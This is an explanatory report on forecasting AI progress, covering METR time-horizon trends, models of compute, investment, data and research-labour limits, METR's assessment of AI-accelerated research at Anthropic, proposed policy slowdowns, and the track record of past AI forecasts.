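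The 2025 data also rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks take between one and four hours, the range where the best systems' horizons lay that year. A few unusual tasks could have made growth look slower or faster than it was, which is a reason for caution about any change of pace over a few months.

### What the theorem adds

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about several logistic curves multiplied together. Each curve stands for a method of improving AI. There are k methods, with inflection points evenly spaced at a distance α of at least 2, and the total at time x is

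f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Before time 0, when every method is still far from its inflection point, the total grows like e^(kx). Between time 0 and the last inflection point, it follows approximately

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

so it keeps growing, but at a falling proportional rate. After the last inflection point the total is between 1/4 and 1, which leaves room for at most a fourfold increase.

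The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the proportional growth rates of its factors. Here, a method well before its inflection point adds 1 to the total rate, while a method well past it adds almost nothing. The total rate is therefore roughly the number of methods that still have room to improve. With five methods, it starts at 5 and falls to 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0.

The theorem is correct, but its plateau follows directly from assuming a fixed list of methods, and it gives no reason to expect a plateau soon. The growth rate in the theorem's simplified model can also only fall, whereas METR and Epoch AI both found that growth sped up after reasoning models appeared. The full fitted model does allow growth to speed up when reasoning is switched on, because of the 1 in its formula.

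Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth was plausible, that their multiplicative assumption needed much more testing, and that dividing progress into only two parts left out other important factors. A later version, accepted as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, had the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In its abstract, they still describe their aim as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they call for more rigorous ways to evaluate forecasts. Their point about fragility holds up well, but the horizon has kept growing exponentially, which counts against the claim in the title.

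### Stacked S-curves

The idea of separate methods is still useful even though the fitted dates were poor. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by 16 over two years and then stops helping. As long as a new method arrives every two years, the horizon doubles every six months on average. If one arrives every year, two are always contributing and the horizon doubles every three months. If the next method arrives four years after the last one, the horizon grows for two years and then stays flat for two.

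Progress made this way is a sum of S-curves. Each method's gains level off, and the total keeps rising only while new methods arrive. The curve up to today looks the same whether the next method is a month or ten years away, so forecasting the bend means forecasting new inventions. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

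The history of the airspeed record shows that a stack can end for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. Scott Alexander describes it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten reply to Ge and colleagues. Propellers gave way to turbojets and eventually to ramjets, and each technology improved until it reached its limits. Ramjets reached theirs at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. According to Alexander, the record has stood since then because nobody had enough economic reason or official support to develop anything faster.

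Knowing how the current method works can help a forecaster estimate when progress will slow. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A small budget item can grow much faster than the whole budget, but only until it becomes a large one. If reinforcement learning went from 1% of the computing budget to 50%, its share would have grown 50-fold, and after that it could only double. Outsiders can look for this cause, but the forecast could still fail if another method took over before the slowdown arrived. Results up to November 2026 don't yet show the slower pace.

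The time between inventions may also shrink if AI systems help find the next method. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic found that most of the company's recent acceleration probably came from AI systems doing AI research, and that no bottleneck had yet appeared. But this evidence comes from a single company, and there may be no other method as productive as reasoning to find, however fast research becomes.

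The essay *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* argues that curve-fitting can't predict events whose causes are not yet at work. It borrows the physicist Didier Sornette's term "dragon-king" for an extreme event whose cause differs from those of the ordinary events before it. A transformative advance in AI might be such an event, in which case extending today's curve would not predict it. The essay recommends watching for conditions that could produce a sudden change, as Sornette's group does when it monitors financial markets for signs of a bubble.

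The essay also argues that forecasters should state in advance what would prove them wrong, and it criticises METR for never saying which results would make it abandon the exponential. It offers Sornette's model of bubbles as an alternative, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date and wobbles at shorter and shorter intervals. If the date passes without a change, the model has failed. But the model has seven adjustable numbers, and the essay says METR has too little data to estimate them reliably, so it makes no forecast with the model. Ge and colleagues' simple curve does surprisingly well by the essay's standard, because it implied a ceiling low enough for the next few systems to test, and they showed that it was wrong.

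### How long do unexplained trends last?

Alexander accepts that exponential growth must end eventually, but he objects to assuming that it will end about when someone happens to analyse it. He cites two earlier examples in which United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected the same of solar power installations, but both trends continued. Because Alexander picked these cases as notable failures, they show that people can predict a bend too early many times in a row, but not how often such predictions are wrong.

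He thinks it is best to understand the process behind a trend, as an engineer might when calculating the top speed of a ramjet. For AI, that understanding is incomplete. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR does not use release dates to calculate horizons, so the exponential growth is an observation, not an assumption of the method. However, no established theory explains why the growth should be exponential or when it should stop.

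For a trend whose cause is completely unknown, Alexander recommends a rule often called Lindy's Law: expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. Suppose that a trend is T years old and that today is a random moment in its total life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The trend will last more than x further years only if this share is less than T/(T + x), so

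P(more than x further years) = T / (T + x)

The probability is one half when x equals T, which gives the rule. It is three quarters when x is T/3 and one quarter when x is 3T, so the middle half of the distribution runs from T/3 to 3T. Alexander takes the AI trend to be seven years old and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The formula gives the same figure, since 1 − 7/9 is 22%. He says the rule holds "on average", but it holds only for the median, because very long trends are common enough in this distribution to make the mean infinite.

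The result depends heavily on when the trend began. The table shows the formula's results on 5 December 2026 for two starting dates, the releases of GPT-2 and o1-preview.

| | Trend dated from February 2019 | Trend dated from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 7.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Middle half of remaining life | 2.6 to 23.4 years | 0.7 to 6.7 years |
| Middle half of end dates | mid-2029 to 2050 | late summer 2027 to mid-2033 |
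| Median end date | autumn 2034 | early 2029 |
| Chance of ending within four years | 34% | 64% |

A college planning a four-year degree would conclude that the trend will probably outlast the course if it counts from 2019, but probably won't if it counts from 2024. Alexander prefers 2019, the usual date for the start of the era of scaling up AI systems. But he also says that the count should start from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of its four measures, which supports counting from 2024.

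The two dates can also apply to different trends. The clock that starts in 2024 applies to the recent trend, with a doubling time of about four months. The clock that starts in 2019 applies to exponential growth more broadly, including the older pace of about seven months. If the doubling time returned to seven months and stayed there, the recent trend would be over and the capability curve would have flattened, but the longer trend would continue.

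Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, so nobody can establish whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" in any absolute sense. A forecaster can still apply the rule to METR's time horizon, but another measure might give a different answer.

The assumption of a random moment is doubtful too. People study a trend when it is striking, and they may be more likely to do so at some stages than at others. The rule also covers every way a trend can end, including an acceleration like the one in AI progress in 2024. The 64% in the table is therefore the chance of any lasting change within four years, and the chance of a slowdown is that figure minus the chance of another acceleration.

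The rule also doesn't narrow down how capable AI will be when the change comes. Counting from 2024 and assuming a doubling time of four months, the middle half of the distribution runs from 2 further doublings to 20, so the horizon could grow anywhere from about fivefold to about a millionfold. There is a 50% chance that the outcome falls outside that range.

Alexander argues that anyone who expects AI to stop short of a worrying level must either explain what will stop it or say why this rule doesn't apply. It is fair to ask the same of people who expect the present pace to last for a decade. Under the rule, the chance of that is only 18% when counting from 2024.

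## What could slow AI progress, and when?

Most estimates that give a date for a slowdown put it between 2027 and about 2030. By then, developers may have little room left to lengthen training runs or shift more computing power into reinforcement learning, and they may struggle to find new text and pay for more chips. These limits would mostly slow progress gradually. Governments and companies could also slow it deliberately. However, AI systems are speeding up AI research, and the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled since October 2025.

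### Training compute, chips and electricity

Training compute is the number of calculations it takes to train an AI system. More compute lets a developer train a larger system on more data. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the training compute of notable AI systems had grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 940 septillion (9.4 × 10²⁶) calculations. But about half of the notable systems have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a recent slowdown could go unnoticed.

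Developers have raised training compute partly by training models for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, training runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). If training compute would otherwise keep growing 4.3-fold a year, it would grow about threefold a year once runs stop getting longer. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

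The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

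A few developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their compute grows 3.5-fold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter in 2025 to about half in 2027 and nearly all in 2029. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI also expects the leading companies' share to grow quickly for a few years, after which continued scaling would require an economic transformation.

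Larger increases in compute also take longer to deliver. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent chips almost at once but waits about half a year to buy tens of thousands of them. Building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Overall, each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait.

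Longer waits matter because investors are unsure of their returns. They would rather pay for one stage and see whether it earns money before deciding on the next, so a longer wait delays every later decision. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have given it a trillion dollars' worth of compute by around 2030. Longer waits would delay that to around 2035. The effect could be smaller, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

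So far, compute spending has sped up. Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 show OpenAI's tripling each year and Anthropic's quadrupling. The forecast slowdown had therefore not begun by autumn 2026, although its largest effects were always expected later in the decade.

Electricity is another physical limit. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Meta's Hyperion data centre will need more than 1.5 gigawatts, and the company expects to finish it in late 2029 or 2030.

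Adding chips also helps only up to a point, because some steps of a training computation must wait for earlier ones. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) calls this limit a "latency wall". The same study notes that fourfold annual growth in training compute is unusually fast. At their peaks, human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year and mobile phone adoption twofold.

*What will AI look like in 2030?* (Owen, 2025), a study that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, nevertheless concludes that scaling will probably continue until 2030. Owen judges that the limits on data, power, investment and efficiency can be overcome on current trends. This would require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and gigawatts of power.

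### What slower compute growth would do to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how long a compute slowdown would delay progress. They start from two equations. In the first, the time horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms:

H = F(A × C)

If A doubles, a developer gets the same result from half the compute. The second equation describes how quickly researchers improve A when they have an amount E of compute for experiments:

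dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

A positive b means that the proportional growth of A slows as A rises, unless E rises too. In other words, ideas get harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times that rate. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/b) × g

where γ is the effect of training compute on the horizon when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If γ and λ/b stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

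The researchers tested whether γ is constant using two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family has systems of several sizes, trained with the same methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute, as expected if γ is constant. But the test covered only two families, and the line levelled off slightly for the largest systems.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the trend implies. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

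Diminishing returns would make the delays much longer. When the researchers let γ fall as compute grows, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Adding research staff to the model made little difference. Halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The dates in this forecast are outdated because the researchers started from a doubling time of seven months, and growth has since been much faster. If the best systems can now complete tasks that take a person a week, as Faisal reported, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach it in mid-2027, before the projected compute slowdown, which would then delay only longer horizons.

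The faster growth also raises doubts about the model itself. If compute growth sets the pace, progress shouldn't speed up much unless compute growth does. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up without faster growth in training compute.

### Investment and revenue

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. If spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $160 billion a year in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029, which is more than any company has ever had in annual revenue.

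The essay *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until around 2050. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a system learns from a very large body of text.

The companies that build data centres are already near the limit of what they can pay for out of current income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to use their savings, borrow or sell shares. They could do so for years if investors expect high returns, but the pace of building would depend more on investors' confidence.

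Revenue is the best evidence that investors will get their money back. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. That would be fast enough to keep up with compute spending. But Fortune later reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

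Two flat months at one company are weak evidence of falling demand. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI systems read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Strong demand brings in money for research, but serving customers uses chips that researchers could otherwise use.

A loss of confidence among investors would take time to affect capability, because data centres already under construction would keep adding compute for a year or more. Growth in compute could then stall until revenue caught up and building resumed, so progress in capability might pause and then recover.

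### Training data

A larger system needs more text to learn from. If a developer divides extra compute evenly between a larger system and more text, a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text. Compute is growing 4.3-fold a year, so the text required roughly doubles every year.

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that developers will run out of natural text around 2029. The amount of text they need doubles each year, so even if twice as much text existed, they would run out only about a year later. They would then have to use text more efficiently or rely more on other material, including data that AI systems produce. Owen expects them to succeed. If the substitutes worked less well than new text, each increase in compute would bring a smaller gain, and progress would slow gradually.

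### Reinforcement learning and tasks without quick checks

Reinforcement learning's share of compute can't keep growing forever, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this limit would slow progress in 2026 or 2027. The time horizon was then growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

For example, suppose that total compute grows fourfold a year and the compute used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold, starting from 5% of the total. Reinforcement learning's share reaches 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. During the fourth year, its growth must fall to little more than fourfold. Outsiders can't say precisely when this slowdown will come without knowing each developer's share.

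*Slowdown After 2028* also points to some evidence that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities a system already gained in pretraining. If so, the gains from reasoning training would run out once it had drawn out most of those abilities, and further progress would again depend on pretraining.

Reinforcement learning is also much slower on tasks whose results can't be checked quickly. If it takes six months to find out whether a research plan works, the system must wait six months for its first result. A developer can test many plans at once or ask experts to rate them early, but experiments cost money and experts can be wrong.

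Nobody has a good estimate of when this limit might take effect. It might not slow the main capability trends, because METR's tasks and the ECI's benchmarks mostly have results that a computer can check. AI could keep improving at those tasks while progress on judgment, where early results were poor, remained slow. That would give colleges a reason to focus more on teaching students to choose and review projects than on teaching them to write routine code.

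### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These limits could all arrive on schedule without slowing progress if AI systems made research productive enough. The best evidence on this comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI systems.

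METR's access was unusually deep but had limits. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased systems and learned when most employees had started using them. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try those systems itself. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

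Most of the METR team share the estimate of a doubled pace, which has a range of 1.3 to 3 and applies only to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for it comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on AECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

The 95% interval for that figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each system's score. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' systems lowered the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its systems to benchmarks less than other developers do.

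Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public systems could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. With the scores of newer, unreleased systems included, a lasting change of pace looks more likely. Outsiders could also miss a slowdown, because capability curves use public release dates.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. One researcher said testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so people skipped some experiments they would now run. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

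METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The published figures alone support some acceleration, but they don't establish that AI caused most of it. Readers must rely on METR's judgment for that, and METR itself called this reliance less than ideal.

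### Why doubled progress needs much faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate the two sources of progress, more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress must become three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two units and compute one, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

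Second, researchers need compute as well as time to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(experimental compute × research labour)

If compute stays fixed, labour must increase ninefold to triple the rate. The same calculation turns Cotra's range of 2 to 3 into 4 to 9. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that labour and compute are equally important. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two thirds of the weight, in which case tripling the rate would take about five times as much labour. If labour had only one third of the weight, it would take 27 times as much.

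The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months of rapid progress researchers need even more help to keep up the pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about tenfold, but stresses that it is very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal system made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, because feeling faster at one's own work is different from improving the company's AI systems faster.

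The same effect could end the acceleration. Suppose that keeping the pace steady requires research input, meaning labour and experimental compute combined, to double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles. This is close to the estimate Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI. Input must then double every year if efficiency doubles once a year, and grow eightfold every year if efficiency doubles three times a year. Hiring can't provide that, since OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year. If AI made researchers ten times as productive but their productivity then stayed at that level, progress would gradually return to its old pace.

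### Can the research feedback loop keep going?

The acceleration can continue if better AI systems keep adding enough research labour to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

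Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence for the first link, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labour. The second link is less certain. If experiments need more and more compute, extra labour eventually does little to speed progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) called this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware, but ultimately found it unconvincing.

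A doubled pace of progress without faster compute growth counts against the strictest version of the objection, which says that extra labour hardly helps. Davidson thinks that compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers couldn't find or use them until they had more training compute. Davidson concludes that whether progress will keep accelerating "could go either way".

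Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra says that a simple extrapolation of the acceleration implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. But in October 2026 AI still couldn't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. Most of METR's evidence also came from tasks with clear answers. If choosing what to investigate is the hardest part of research to automate, people could remain the bottleneck even after AI takes over most of the programming.

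Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even without a self-sustaining loop. Progress would then stay faster until compute, money or ideas ran short.

### A deliberate slowdown

Laws or agreements could slow AI even if every technical input kept growing. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, citing AI's growing role in building its successors.

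In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that governments be able to block risky training and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger system to help build the next one. If each new generation normally took four months, this wait would reduce the pace by a third to two fifths. This is an upper limit because researchers could keep working with older systems in the meantime.

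Several proposals in the US Congress could slow AI progress, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it at the beginning of 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development altogether.

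Companies' own rules could also slow AI progress, but only if crossing a threshold obliges someone to act. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before and plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July systems had crossed its early warning threshold.

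A deliberate slowdown could unfold differently from the others. A ban on large training runs could stop capabilities from rising abruptly, but they might catch up quickly after the ban ended if researchers had kept improving their methods. A rule that only delayed releases would slow progress in publicly available models while companies' internal models kept improving.

### The limits compared

A student who enrols in 2026 and graduates in 2030 will be in college for most of the dates in the table. The dates are rough, and several limits could take effect at the same time. For instance, a shortage of money would also reduce the supply of chips and the number of experiments.

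| Limit | Likely effect on the capability curve | Plausible dates | Early sign to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training runs | Gentle slowing | Around 2027 (2025 to 2029) | Training runs approach nine months |
| Reinforcement learning's share of compute | Gentle slowing, perhaps back to the pace before 2024 | 2026 or 2027 | Developers report that it takes up about half of training compute |
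| Chips, data centres and electricity | Gentle slowing | From about 2028 into the 2030s | Computing power of chips sold grows well below 2.5-fold a year |
| Investment | Pause then recovery, or a long slowdown | Around 2029, sooner if revenue stalls | Revenue grows more slowly than compute spending for several quarters |
| Natural text | Gentle slowing | Around 2029 | Larger pretraining runs bring smaller gains |
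| Tasks without quick checks | Little change on most tests, slow progress on judgment | No reliable date | Scores on judgment tasks lag further behind scores in software |
| Ideas getting harder to find | Recent acceleration gradually fades | When AI's contribution to research stops growing fast enough | Progress slows although researchers use more AI |
| Law or agreement | Sharp stop, or pause then recovery | Mid-2028 for most of the SAFE AI Act if Congress passed it in early 2027; a company agreement could start sooner | Congress passes a binding limit, or leading developers agree on a waiting period |

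## How accurate have past forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how soon it would drive cars or replace workers. People who made forecasts for 2025, however, got most test scores roughly right but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. These errors are a good reason to plan for a wide range of outcomes, but they don't justify raising every new forecast, because the raised forecasts would be even further off if progress slowed.

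### Tests that AI passed early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind took part. On MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, the best score was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022. It reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. The forecasters had considered both results very unlikely. They also somewhat underestimated progress on a video benchmark, but overestimated it on a test of how well image recognition copes with deliberately altered pictures.

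The MATH forecast of 12.7% was too low because Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day of the deadline. If Google had released the result a day later, the forecast would have been too high. Other evidence still suggests that the score was a surprise. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by then, and Minerva passed 50% four years earlier.

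Some forecasts for June 2023 were much better. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's personal July 2022 forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the methods of two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

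A larger contest produced similar errors. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects of the questions and others superforecasters, who have strong records on general forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group gave to what later happened:

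| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models contributed to all four outcomes, so anyone who underestimated those models would probably have been wrong about all four. The outcomes are therefore not independent evidence of bias.

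The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks experts and superforecasters for predictions. In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered questions for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), including how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. The median answer was 60% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

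The experts probably didn't expect the event so soon, although the fact that it happened doesn't make their 60% forecast wrong. If the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies only about a 7% chance by November 2026. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put that chance even lower.

LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon also looked low almost immediately. In April 2026 the best horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3.1 hours.

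The same experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Faisal reported that task length in general was doubling every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has grown at that rate since May, it passed eight hours in about October 2026.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It has also asked when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the years by which the researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance:

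| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to do all tasks hardly moved in six years, then came 13 years closer in the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers evidently thought they had underestimated AI. But the way AI Impacts asked the question made an even larger difference. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. The gap of about 70 years between the dates for tasks and occupations is hard to explain, because occupations are made up of tasks. These dates are too inconsistent for a college to rely on, and nobody can check them yet.

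Predictions about single tasks are easier to check. Levermore (2023) looked at 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and estimated that the researchers had expected AI to manage about nine of them by early 2023. By Levermore's count, it had managed ten. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if AI managed the task and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

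The forecast number of tasks was about right because the errors cancelled out. AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and programming, but more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers expected AI to take ten years to write good Python code and five and a half to fold laundry as well as a person. By early 2023 it could write the code but not fold the laundry. They also gave AI a 10% chance of producing and proving theorems fit for top journals within ten years, and a 50% chance within fifty years. After ten years AI is proving theorems of that standard, but the milestone also requires AI to come up with them.

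Grace and colleagues note that respondents to the 2022 and 2023 surveys predicted later dates than respondents in 2016 for 15 of the 18 shared tasks. The predicted dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also became later.

### Forecasts for 2025

After several years of surprises, forecasters in late 2024 predicted AI test scores for the end of 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assesses forecasts from 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. The table shows their median forecasts.

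| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
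| Americans who call advancing technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

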